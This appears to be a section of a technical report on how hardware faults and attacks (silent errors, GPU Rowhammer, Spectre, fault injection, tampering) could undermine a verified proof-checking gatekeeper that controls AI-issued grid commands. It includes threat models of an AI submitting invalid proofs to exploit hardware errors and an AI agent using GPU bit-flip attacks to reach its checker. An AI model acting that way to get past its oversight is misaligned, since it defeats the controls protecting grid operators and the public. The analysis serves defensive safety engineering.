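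This estimate is still pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every proof is invalid, and only an invalid proof can be wrongly accepted. If only 1% of submitted proofs are invalid, the yearly figure for a million checks a day falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. An AI that kept submitting invalid proofs, hoping a hardware error would get one accepted, would push the figure back up towards 10⁻⁴, but no higher unless the system also ran more checks.

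The one in 1,000 is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody seems to have measured how often a hardware error flips a proof checker's verdict. The nearest evidence comes from Chatzopoulos and colleagues, who simulated about 225,000 faulty processors running 30 ordinary programs. In programs that search and sort, faults in the circuit that adds whole numbers rarely led to silent errors. These programs use the adder to compute memory addresses and determine which step to run next, so a wrong sum usually crashed them. Faults in the multiplier caused about a hundred times as many silent errors, and faults in the units that process many numbers at once caused even more in programs that rely on them. A proof checker spends most of its time comparing symbols and following references, which is closer to searching and sorting than to matrix arithmetic, so many faults would stop it before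 it could give a wrong verdict.

The structure of a proof also makes it less likely that a random error will cause the checker to accept an invalid proof. Suppose a proof has a million steps, one of them false. If an error occurs in the checking of another step, the checker still rejects the proof when it reaches the false one. To get the proof accepted, the error has to affect the check of the false step or something the whole check depends on, such as the place where the program stores its verdict. For long proofs, one in 1,000 may be much too high. But this argument assumes that errors occur at random, and a defective circuit may go wrong on exactly the pattern that the false step contains.

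The calculation also leaves out errors that occur while the command is being sent to the batteries. If 40 megawatts changes to 104 after the check, the batteries can receive the wrong command even though the proof was valid. This risk is easier to manage, because a checksum sent with the command can reveal the change. Lei and colleagues found no silent errors in communication between GPUs, and they suggest this is because those links have several layers of checks.

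### One bad core

The fleet evidence suggests that a large majority of processors almost never err and a few err repeatedly, so an average of 1,000 FIT probably doesn't describe the risk of each individual processor.

A million one-second checks a day would keep about twelve processors busy. By Google's figures, the chance that at least one of the twelve is defective is about 1.2%. If none is, the risk from accidental errors is close to zero. If one is, and it errs at the median rate for defective chips, it will make about seven silent errors a year during its share of the checks. If one error in 1,000 flips the verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict that year is 0.7%. Multiplying 1.2% by 0.7% gives roughly the same 10⁻⁴ as before, but this is an average across operators, and any one operator's risk is either much lower or much higher.

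The worst faulty chips are also far worse than the median one. In just over half of Alibaba's combinations of faulty processor and failed test, errors came more than once a minute. A checker that triggered a fault at that rate, on one of the twelve processors, would make about 500,000 silent errors a year and, on the same assumption, return about 500 wrong verdicts. This is an extreme case, since Wang and colleagues measured those rates on tests already known to fail, and people would probably notice such a processor because it would crash programs or reject valid proofs. One faulty processor at Alibaba produced 26 false reports of invalid data in four and a half hours. But the damage done before anyone notices depends on the particular chip and program, and the fleet average is a poor guide to either.

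Running the check again works for an error caused by a particle strike, but it may not for one caused by a defect in the chip. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each of their bad GPUs. On some, every replay went wrong, so a second run of a check on such a chip would repeat the error. On others, only about one replay in a hundred million went wrong.

Vavelidou and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence that rerunning computations can expose faults. They modified ordinary programs so that many instructions ran twice in quick succession, and tried them on more than 3,000 servers that Google knew or suspected to be defective. This exposed many faults, because the same instruction with the same inputs often gave two different answers, depending on what else the processor had been doing. Only one of the defective servers they analysed showed its fault when a test consisted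 of a single instruction. Comparing the two answers can't detect a fault that gives the same wrong answer both times, so the results don't measure how common such faults are.

Repeated errors also tend to resemble one another. At Alibaba, a faulty processor tended to flip the same bits each time it ran a given test. Lei and colleagues ran one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and saw only three different wrong results. A proof checker's final answer has only two possible values, so two wrong runs on an invalid proof will always agree, and comparing their intermediate results would reveal more than comparing their final answers.

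Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, describes tracing one such fault. Starting in April 2024, a small share of its encrypted keys would not decrypt because a single processor instruction sometimes gave a wrong answer on one particular cloud machine. The company noticed because its encryption method includes a test that fails if the data have changed. No such test would catch a wrong "accept", so the operator would learn of it only from the batteries' behavior.

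Repeating the check on another machine deals with a defect confined to one chip, and it costs far less than building perfect hardware. It does not help with a design error that both machines share. A FIT rate cannot describe such an error either, because the error depends on the computation rather than on elapsed time.

### The large model and the small checker

Nearly all the silent errors in an AI project will occur in the AI model, because nearly all the computing happens there. At ByteDance's rate, a training run the size of the one in the Llama 3 log would contain about eleven incidents. The checker in the worked case uses about 100,000 processor-hours a year, less than 1% of what that training run used in 54 days.

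Hardware errors during training can do lasting damage to a model. Ma and colleagues trained language models on 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service, and compared them step by step with healthy ones. In any single step the errors were small, at most about 5% of the size of the correct update. Over a longer run, models trained on faulty and healthy machines had almost the same training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, but their internal numbers drifted apart. During later fine-tuning, some faulty machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in a few cases ruined the model.

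The errors that disturb training most visibly are not always the most harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at different places in two small language models during training. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the values that determine how strongly each word influences the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end. Errors in most other forward calculations caused bigger jumps that faded with further training. The experiment corrupted a large number of values, 100,000 in each affected step, so it is better evidence about which errors last than about how much harm a natural fault does.

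None of this weakens the grid gatekeeper's guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the AI. A model damaged by a faulty GPU may propose poor actions or fail to find proofs, and the grid will then spend more time under its backup controller. Without a gatekeeper, the same errors go straight into the output. Meta warns that silent errors in a running model can bypass rules on privacy and data integrity.

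The separation depends on having something small to check. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker kind of verifier, which only estimates the probability of harm. If it does so by running simulations on 1,000 GPUs for a day and produces no proof, those GPUs belong to the trusted computing base. At ByteDance's rate, the chance of at least one silent incident during that day is about 1.2%. A single wrong simulation among millions would hardly change the estimate, but a faulty GPU could if it got all of its simulations wrong in the same direction.

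## Hardware as a target for attackers

The estimate of two wrong verdicts in a million years for the grid gatekeeper covers only accidental errors. An attacker who can cause errors at will is not limited to the accidental error rate. An error has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping the verdict, but an attacker can improve those odds by aiming the errors or trying repeatedly.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked neural networks by flipping single bits in a graphics card's memory. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, or 36 seconds each. For a rough estimate, suppose an attacker could submit bad proofs and corrupt the gatekeeper's memory at that pace, and one flip in 1,000 caused a wrong "accept". The average wait for a wrong "accept" would be ten hours. A real proof checker may be much harder to attack than a neural network, but this estimate doesn't depend on the hardware's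 accidental failure rate, so lowering that rate would not help.

The attacker also chooses when to strike. A wrong command to the batteries does the most damage on a cold evening when the grid has little power to spare, and accidents rarely coincide with such evenings.

Repeating the check on a second machine may also help less against attackers than against accidents. If both machines have to go wrong during the same check, the chance per attempt falls to one in a million, and the average wait rises to more than a year. But if the attacker can corrupt the checker on one machine and leave it corrupted while working on the other, the average wait is only about twenty hours.

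### The assumptions that attacks break

Proofs about software take certain behaviour of the hardware for granted. Four classes of attack each make a different assumption false.

- Memory keeps its contents. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The program can thereby change data that it has no permission to write.
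- Isolated programs learn nothing of each other. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that became public in January 2018, let one program infer another's secrets from side effects of the processor's work.
- Instructions execute as specified. In physical fault injection, someone disturbs a chip's voltage or clock, or fires a laser at it, so that it skips an instruction or computes a wrong result. The skipped instruction could be the one that rejects a proof.
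- The chip is the one its designers specified. In supply-chain tampering, someone alters a component between the design office and the customer.

Rowhammer, fault injection and tampering can cause a wrong "accept". Spectre and Meltdown only reveal data, so they matter where safety depends on a secret. The login gate's safety depends entirely on a secret, and the grid gatekeeper would also have one to protect if it signed its commands with a key that the batteries recognise.

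Rowhammer attacks have become easier as memory cells have shrunk. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which flipping a bit took 139,000 accesses in an older type of computer memory and 4,800 in a newer, low-power type.

### Flipped bits in AI accelerators

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 of the kind used in workstations and some clouds. The card's error correction was off, and the attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim. Lin and colleagues found just eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, and tried four of those flips on five image-recognition networks.

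Two of the four bit flips could each reduce the networks' accuracy from an average of 71% to about 0.1%, which is equivalent to random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. These flips hit the top bit of a weight's exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536 in the 16-bit format the networks used. The other two hit less significant bits and changed almost nothing. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which weight to hit, because moving the victim's data around and trying again destroyed nearly all accuracy within eight attempts.

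Turning on error correction stopped this attack but slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, later overcame this defence. They raised the number of flips on the same model of card from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000, and reached 377,000 on another. With so many flips, some land too close together for the hardware to correct. With error correction on, they crashed the A6000 about once an hour on average. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights, partly because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error it can't correct.

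Other 2026 attacks spread from the graphics card to the rest of the computer. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two teams that used bit flips in GPU memory to take full control of the host machine. Both attacks worked only if the machine's IOMMU, which limits the memory that attached devices can reach, was off, as it is by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) also used bit flips to gain system-wide control. heise online's *GPUBreach* explains that the attack reached the main processor by using memory errors in NVIDIA's drivers.

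These takeovers threaten a gatekeeper much more than ruined neural networks do, because a takeover can reach the proof checker. If the checker runs on the same server as the AI's GPU, an AI agent that can write and run its own GPU programs has the access needed to start these attacks.

Altered weights can also do subtler harm than a collapse in accuracy. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that it could remotely change a model's weights to raise its forecast of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. NVIDIA replied that strong controls on memory access block this attack. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, though two independent experts endorsed its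 findings.

The Rowhammer evidence comes from workstation cards, but companies train and run the largest models on server chips with a different, stacked type of memory. In the 2025 experiments, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on one such chip, the A100. They couldn't tell whether its memory resists disturbance better, has a better defence, or corrects the flips before they are visible. According to *GPUBreach*, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs with this memory as of May 2026. Laboratory tests on an earlier generation of the memory did flip bits after about 20,000 accesses, so it isn't immune in principle.

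### What Spectre did to a verified kernel

Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discovery of Spectre as showing that the discarded work can still leave observable effects. For example, it may load data into the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. A program that times its own memory accesses can then work out which memory another program's discarded instructions accessed. Meltdown more directly allowed an ordinary program on affected processors to access the operating system's memory in the brief interval before the processor blocked the access.

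The seL4 kernel has proofs of integrity (programs can't change each other's data without permission) and confidentiality (programs can't read each other's secrets). Spectre only reads data, so it didn't affect the integrity proof. The confidentiality proof covers "storage channels", which pass information through the contents of memory, but not "timing channels", which pass it through how long operations take. It also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that matters, which the developers acknowledge is false.

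Spectre showed how much the theorem left out, but did not refute it. Two programs that the kernel had provably isolated might still share the circuits that predict the next instruction, and one could learn about the other through them. In 2020, a Trustworthy Systems presentation still listed timing channels among the threats that the proofs did not rule out.

The seL4 group had anticipated the problem. *Crisis*, from CSIRO, the Australian research agency then hosting the group, recalls the group's September 2017 paper, "Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It", which argued that nobody could write an operating system free of timing channels until manufacturers specified how their processors behave over time. When Meltdown became public a few months later, the developers added a workaround to the version of seL4 for Intel-compatible processors, but they did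 not think it was satisfactory to patch one published attack after another.

As a long-term solution, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* (2018) proposes that an operating system should prevent programs from influencing each other's timing, just as it already prevents them from writing to each other's memory. One mechanism gives each isolated group of programs its own copy of the kernel, so that the groups no longer interact through a shared one. The paper concludes that complete protection is impossible on present hardware and calls for a new contract between hardware and software. Researchers have since proved a time-protection property for a generic model of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems is now trying to prove it for seL4 itself, but that work still depends entirely on the new contract.

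The existing contract, the instruction set architecture, specifies what each instruction computes but not the traces it leaves. Two processors can therefore meet the same contract and leak information differently. In 2018 the foundation behind RISC-V, an open instruction set, said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. Lyu and colleagues recount that other researchers later demonstrated several Spectre attacks on commercial RISC-V chips, and found that defences need testing on each processor design separately.

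New attacks of this kind were still appearing in 2026. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* describes one that uses the brief interval between a processor clearing its predictions and using them again. According to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026), an ordinary user's program read the operating system's memory with about 92% accuracy, with all the modern defences against that type of Spectre attack switched on. The data included the administrator's entry in the password file, the kind of secret the login gate relies on. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) responds that the company has seen no complete real-world attack on its processors and that its existing guidance is sufficient. In September, Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026) reported another attack, on the compilers inside web browsers and other software.

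### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

Verified software has nevertheless done very well against skilled attackers while running on unverified processors. The best-known case is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme began with a hobbyist quadcopter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a "red team" of professional hackers broke into the original version through a flaw in its video camera. They overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their base.

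The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods, as DARPA (2025) recounts. They used the seL4 kernel to keep the parts of the software separate. Boeing's engineers applied the same approach to Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Much of the helicopter's software was still ordinary, unproven code that the kernel was meant to confine.

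The red team had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. Lifeboat Foundation's *DARPA perfects hacker-proof computer code* reports that the team had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to the onboard network than real attackers could expect. When the team's first attempts failed, DARPA gave it control of the partition that ran the helicopter's camera. DARPA reports that the team could neither leave that partition nor disturb anything outside it, and that it failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

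Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) gives the routes of entry as Wi-Fi for the quadcopter and a USB port for the helicopter. An attacker on the Wi-Fi could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera but couldn't reach its flight controls. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, where it again withstood attack, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team.

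HACMS is strong evidence that the easiest way to attack the original quadcopter was through a software bug. After the software rewrite, a well-informed team that already had access inside the machine couldn't find a successful attack in six weeks, even though nobody had proved anything about the processors. For an operator worried about attackers of roughly that strength, verifying the software provided a great deal of protection without verified hardware.

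The test can't show that the hardware would resist a stronger attacker. Attacks through Wi-Fi, USB and a captured camera mostly test the software's isolation. The demonstrations were also over by August 2017, when Aviation Today reported on them, and Spectre didn't become public until January 2018. If Spectre affected the processor, an attacker inside the camera's partition might have been able to read the keys to the radio link. DARPA's statement that the hackers "were mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" is too strong, because the guarantee depended on the processor behaving as the proof assumed. A government with a laboratory and several years could look for ways to break that assumption.

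### AI systems as hardware attackers

AI may make that sort of search much easier. The clearest 2026 result concerns firmware, the software built into a machine that runs before its operating system. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an internal research model found a flaw in the open-source code beneath most server firmware. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) adds that Google's AI had flagged the same flaw in May, about four months earlier. People had missed the flaw since April 2008, and the two AI systems found it independently.

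An attacker who can reach a server while it boots over the network can crash it. One who also knows the exact firmware version may be able to run code before the operating system loads. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system despite Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent that. On a gatekeeper, this would allow an attacker to replace the proof checker before it ran. Nobody has reported a real attack using the flaw, but the fix may take months to reach machines already in use.

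Firmware is code, and AI systems are already good at finding bugs in code. The evidence that they can find flaws in the silicon itself is more preliminary. Lyu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents 26 questions about processor features that matter for Spectre attacks, such as how many return addresses a chip remembers. The agents designed experiments, wrote test programs and interpreted the measurements without seeing the chip's design. On a commercial RISC-V processor, 81% of their attempts at questions with known answers were correct, and they answered 94% of those questions correctly at least once in five attempts. On a simulated processor, the figures were 83% and 100%.

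This is the preparatory work for an attack or a defence, and specialists have had to repeat much of it for each new chip. The agents mapped known mechanisms and found no new flaw, but they used a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger one would probably do better. Defenders have access to the same tools. In *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, Intel announces plans to scan its firmware with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and to try the model on some of its hardware. But flaws in silicon are much harder to repair than flaws in firmware, so attackers may gain more than defenders from AI that finds flaws in chips already in use.

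### Remote and physical access

Attackers can use software to carry out both Rowhammer and Spectre attacks. They usually need to run a program on the target machine, but this can be easy. GPUHammer cites earlier Rowhammer attacks launched from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and over a network. In 2026 researchers found a leak in AMD processors that a malicious website could exploit.

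An attacker has to open the machine to inject faults with a laser. Voltage attacks don't always require physical access, because many processors let software adjust their voltage. In 2019 the Plundervolt attack showed that a program with administrator rights could lower an Intel processor's voltage until it made calculation errors. Conference Intel's *Conjuring Hardware Failures to Breach CPU Privilege Boundaries* (2025) summarises a talk in which Christopher Domas triggered real hardware error signals on AMD processors with software alone, and used them to take over the most privileged level of firmware.

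Some attacks do require physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and read data that AMD's technology was supposed to keep secret. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because it doesn't claim that the technology resists physical attacks. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes a $10 rig for altering memory modules so that they give the processor false information when it starts. A dishonest supplier could do this before delivery, so supply-chain tampering requires physical access to the component but not to the site where it is used.

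Renting computers in a cloud adds another possible attacker, the company that owns them. Tom's Hardware reports an attack in which a malicious cloud host could read a customer's protected memory on AMD servers. The host could also forge the chip's report that remote customers use to check what software it is running. An operator who rented the gatekeeper's server would have had no reliable way to confirm that it was running the real proof checker.

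A grid operator can avoid many of these attacks by running the gatekeeper on its own machine, in a locked room, with nobody else's programs on it. The proofs must still come from outside, and whoever writes a proof has some influence over which parts of memory the checker accesses and how often. The batteries are harder to protect because they may be at hundreds of unguarded sites, where an intruder could tamper with the electronics that receive the approved command.

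## What a proof about hardware covers

A "verified processor" is an ordinary chip made from a design that someone has proved a theorem about. The theorem is usually that the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) design implements its instruction set architecture (ISA) for every program and every input. The ISA specifies what each instruction computes. The RTL design describes the registers, the logic between them and how both change at each tick of a clock. Engineers write the RTL design in a language such as Verilog, and software tools turn it into a physical layout.

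Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, proved a typical theorem of this sort about Silver, a small processor they designed themselves. Let Nextᵏ(s) be the state that the ISA prescribes after k instructions from state s, and C(m) the state of the circuit after m clock ticks. If the two start in matching states and the memory behaves as assumed, then:

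for every k there is an m such that C(m) matches Nextᵏ(s)

An attempt to prove this for the Pentium would have failed at the five missing table entries, because the ISA specifies the result of every division. But the theorem doesn't fix m, so the circuit may take any number of ticks. Lööw and colleagues call the correspondence "quite weak" because it doesn't describe the circuit partway through an instruction. They needed a separate proof that the processor does nothing further once a program has finished. They cite the controversies over Viper, an earlier processor, and warn that anyone who calls a processor verified must be precise about what they have proved and down to what level.

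Researchers can also prove such theorems about processors that were not designed with a proof in mind. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* describes work at Oxford and Cambridge on Microsoft's open-source extension of a small RISC-V processor. The researchers proved that the extended processor's observable behaviour matches RISC-V International's formal specification of the instructions for runs of any length.

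### From a network packet to a light bulb

A proof about a processor guarantees nothing about an application unless it is combined with a proof about the program. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, for a controller that switches a light bulb in response to network commands. Earlier projects had invented simplified instruction sets or used unrealistic inputs and outputs.

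The team began with a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and ordinary C code, as Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written inside Coq, and showed that each worked with its conventional counterpart. The finished proof connects five layers, which mit-plv's *bedrock2*, the project's documentation, describes:

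1. The application statement defines which input/output traces are acceptable. A trace lists every load and store at an address that belongs to an attached device, such as the network card or the switch for the bulb.
2. The program, including its device drivers, is in a C-like language called bedrock2. It runs a setup routine and then repeats one loop forever. A proof shows that the program produces only acceptable traces.
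3. The compiler turns the program into bytes of RISC-V machine code. Its theorem is that if every run of the source program meets a requirement, every run of the compiled code meets it too.
4. The ISA model defines what those bytes do.
5. The processor is a four-stage pipeline, which starts on new instructions before it has finished earlier ones. Its theorem is that this overlap never produces behaviour that the ISA model rules out.

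The proof depends on an invariant, a property that stays true throughout a run. The team proved that the machine has this property at the start, that every step preserves it, and that a machine with this property has an acceptable trace so far. The same kind of induction shows that the grid stays within the recoverable states R.

In *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes*, Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021) explain that the final theorem does not mention RISC-V. If the ISA model had "add" and "subtract" swapped, the compiler would have to emit "subtract" wherever the program adds, and the circuit would have to add whenever it received "subtract". The processor would be useless for anyone else's software, but the bulb would still respond correctly to commands. For the same reason, the team could safely leave virtual memory and floating-point arithmetic out of the model.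 The compiler never uses either, and its proof would fail if it did.

In *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen concludes that verifying neighbouring components separately does not rule out bugs in how they interact. He recommends proving both components against the same interface, then stating the final theorem without mentioning that interface.

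The proof covers the processor only down to its design in Kami, a hardware language inside Coq. To run the design, the team exported it to another hardware language, compiled that to Verilog, and loaded the result onto an FPGA, a chip with circuits that users can configure after manufacture. The theorem doesn't cover these steps, the FPGA itself, the network card, or the relay that switches the bulb. If the relay sticks, the bulb can stay off even though the theorem is true. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital", which slightly overstates its scope, since the network card is also digital.

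A later project is closer to the login gate. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* presents a server that flips one stored bit when it receives an authenticated message. The proof covers all the software on the machine, and the only tool it requires us to trust is Coq's proof checker. But the theorem relies on a definition of machine language, and it again assumes that the processor follows that definition.

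### A proof checker on a verified processor

Silver's proof extends a level below the light bulb's, to the Verilog code. Lööw and colleagues joined Silver to the verified compiler for CakeML, a programming language, and ran several verified programs on the result. One was a checker for mathematical proofs, which is what a gatekeeper needs. But Silver is slow. It took about four hours to compile a one-line program, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. At that ratio, a proof check that takes the Intel chip one second would take Silver more than an hour, far longer than the four seconds the grid gatekeeper has.

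They still had to trust the tool that turned Verilog into an FPGA configuration, the FPGA itself, the memory, and a script on a neighbouring ARM processor that loaded the program. *Lutsig* (2021), a verified compiler for Verilog, addresses the first.

Joining the proofs also exposed a mistake in the CakeML compiler's theorem. The theorem assumed several things about the machine, and when Lööw and colleagues tried to prove these assumptions for Silver, they found that some contradicted each other. No machine can satisfy contradictory assumptions, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any machine. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it before the team tried to prove the assumptions.

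### The same four gaps in a hardware proof

A hardware proof relies on a mathematical description of the circuit and its surroundings, which serves as its world model. In Silver's model, every wire carries a 0 or a 1, and reading a memory address returns whatever the processor last wrote there. Rowhammer makes the assumption about memory false without changing the processor's design.

The ISA is the specification, but Ammann notes that manufacturers typically write it only in prose, over hundreds of pages, with ambiguities that appear when two implementations disagree. Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues (2025) name the lack of accurate specifications for attached devices as a leading cause of bugs in drivers, the programs that operate those devices. They derived a specification for one device controller from its Verilog code and proved that the two agree.

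The verifier may be a proof assistant or, as for CHERIoT-Ibex, a commercial tool, and either could contain a bug. It also runs on a computer, usually one with an unverified processor. The processor is less of a concern because engineers check a design's proof before manufacture and can repeat the check on as many different machines as they like. A gatekeeper with four seconds to decide has far less opportunity to repeat a check.

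### What random testing found in CompCert

A compiler's proof can fail in practice because its model of the processor is wrong. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. Monniaux and Boulmé acknowledge in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) that it has still had bugs, some of which could make it silently produce wrong code.

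The best evidence about where such bugs occur comes from *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (Yang et al., 2011). Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Csmith avoids programs for which the C standard allows several results, so if the same program gives different answers when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently generated wrong code for other valid input.

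CompCert was among them, but its wrong-code bugs were in parts without a proof. Some were in the front end, which converts ordinary C into the form where the proof begins. The others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve a large block of memory, CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The real instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model had no such limit, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler, which turns instructions into bytes, rejected the out-of-range offset, as the developers had expected it to.

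The proved part of the compiler did much better. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), call it striking that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from CompCert, even after about six years of processor time spent looking. Random testing cannot prove that no bugs remain, but the contrast with the other compilers is strong evidence that the proof prevented bugs in the code it covered.

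CompCert's model still differs from real processors in some ways. For example, it has "pseudo-instructions" that reserve memory or copy a block of it in a single step, and unproved code expands these into real instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists that code among the trusted parts. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it difficult to model a processor's instructions correctly, and rely on extensive testing to catch mistakes.

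A joint proof like the light bulb's would have exposed the PowerPC mistake. Trying to prove that a real PowerPC circuit matches CompCert's model would have failed, because a 16-bit field can't hold −44,432, so no circuit can recover that number from it.

### Which failures the proof excludes

Even a flawless RTL-to-ISA proof covers only some of the ways in which hardware fails.

| Failure | Effect of an RTL-to-ISA proof | Reason |
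|---|---|---|
| Design error | Excludes it | The proof fails if the RTL departs from the ISA |
| Manufacturing defect | Leaves it untouched | The chip differs from its design |
| Ageing | Leaves it untouched | The chip gradually stops matching its design |
| Particle strike | Excludes it only with a richer specification | The specification must require correct results after a bit flips |
| Memory disturbance | Leaves it untouched | The proof assumes that memory keeps its contents |
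| Timing leak | Excludes it only with a richer specification | The ISA does not limit how long instructions take |
| Physical fault injection | Leaves it untouched | The attacker pushes the circuit outside its model |
| Tampering | Leaves it untouched | The altered chip has a different design |

The proof rules out design errors only if they are in the RTL and affect behaviour that the ISA defines. The tools that produce the physical layout can still add errors.

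Particle strikes and deliberate bit flips have different entries because a richer specification has to assume a maximum number of flips. Engineers could prove that a circuit gives correct results after any one bit flips, and particles will seldom flip more than one. But attackers can try to flip more, as the GPUThor team did when they produced more flips than the error correction could handle.

Most of the silent errors that Google, Alibaba and ByteDance measured came from defects in individual chips, so a verified design would leave the gatekeeper's assumed rate of 1,000 FIT almost unchanged. It would help with the errors that repeating a computation misses. If Dalrymple's five computing clusters all used the same processor design, a flaw in its RTL could produce the same wrong result on all five, whereas a manufacturing defect in one chip would affect only one cluster. An operator worried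 about both kinds of failure would therefore need both the proof and the duplicate clusters.

### Proofs about timing

Suppose a multiplier finishes in one tick when either number is zero and in three ticks otherwise. It satisfies the theorem about Silver, which requires only that some m exists. But if one of the numbers is secret, an attacker who times the multiplication can learn whether it is zero.

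To exclude the leak, the specification has to compare two runs. Let T(p, x) be a tick-by-tick record of everything an attacker can observe while the processor runs program p with secret x. The processor protects the secret if

T(p, x) = T(p, y) for all secrets x and y

This can't hold for every program, since some programs deliberately print their secrets. So the specification also has to define which programs the processor must protect, as part of the new contract between hardware and software that the seL4 group has called for. A proof covers only what T records. If T leaves out power consumption, an attacker who measures it may still learn the secret.

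Tools for such proofs exist. MIT CSAIL's newer framework, Kôika, tracks exactly what happens in each clock cycle, so its users can prove, one module at a time, that a design is protected against timing attacks. Wang's *BlueVeri* develops a method for verifying the security of processor designs, because it is hard to show that a defence against such leaks is comprehensive.

### AI-written proofs from software to silicon

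AI is now extending proofs on both sides of the ISA. In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported a proof, made with AI agents, about xv6, a small operating system. The proofs about individual functions alone take about 446,000 lines. The main theorem covers several processor cores running at once and power cuts at any moment. It is about the final machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler, but it assumes the official RISC-V model. After finishing the proof in Rocq, the researchers asked an agent to port all of it to Lean, another proof assistant. If a port like this succeeds, a bug in one proof checker is much less likely to undermine the result.

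*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that produced, in seven days, a compiler with proofs in Lean, a small program that switches between tasks, and a chip design. The project submitted the design in August 2026 to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together. The paper calls the hardware modest and presents it as a demonstration that one project can connect a theorem to a design ready for manufacture. The Lean proofs cannot show whether a particular chip will leave the factory without a defect.

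## How far the world model can be trusted

Engineers design chips to behave like the models used in hardware proofs. The grid gatekeeper also needs a model of power lines, batteries, weather and millions of people, and nobody designed most of these to fit a model.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it. The grid examples here are illustrations.

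| Level | World model | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the AI and its training data | An AI trained on years of grid records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next grid state |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | An AI that proposes and weighs many models of the grid |
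| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers check every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A proved limit on how fast a line can heat |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "No command above 50 megawatts leaves the gatekeeper" |

One system can combine world models of different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors, and weaker ones for social behaviour. Level 5 is the safest, but very few safety requirements can be stated at that level. For example, a requirement that no line overheats needs a model of the grid, while a limit on commands does not.

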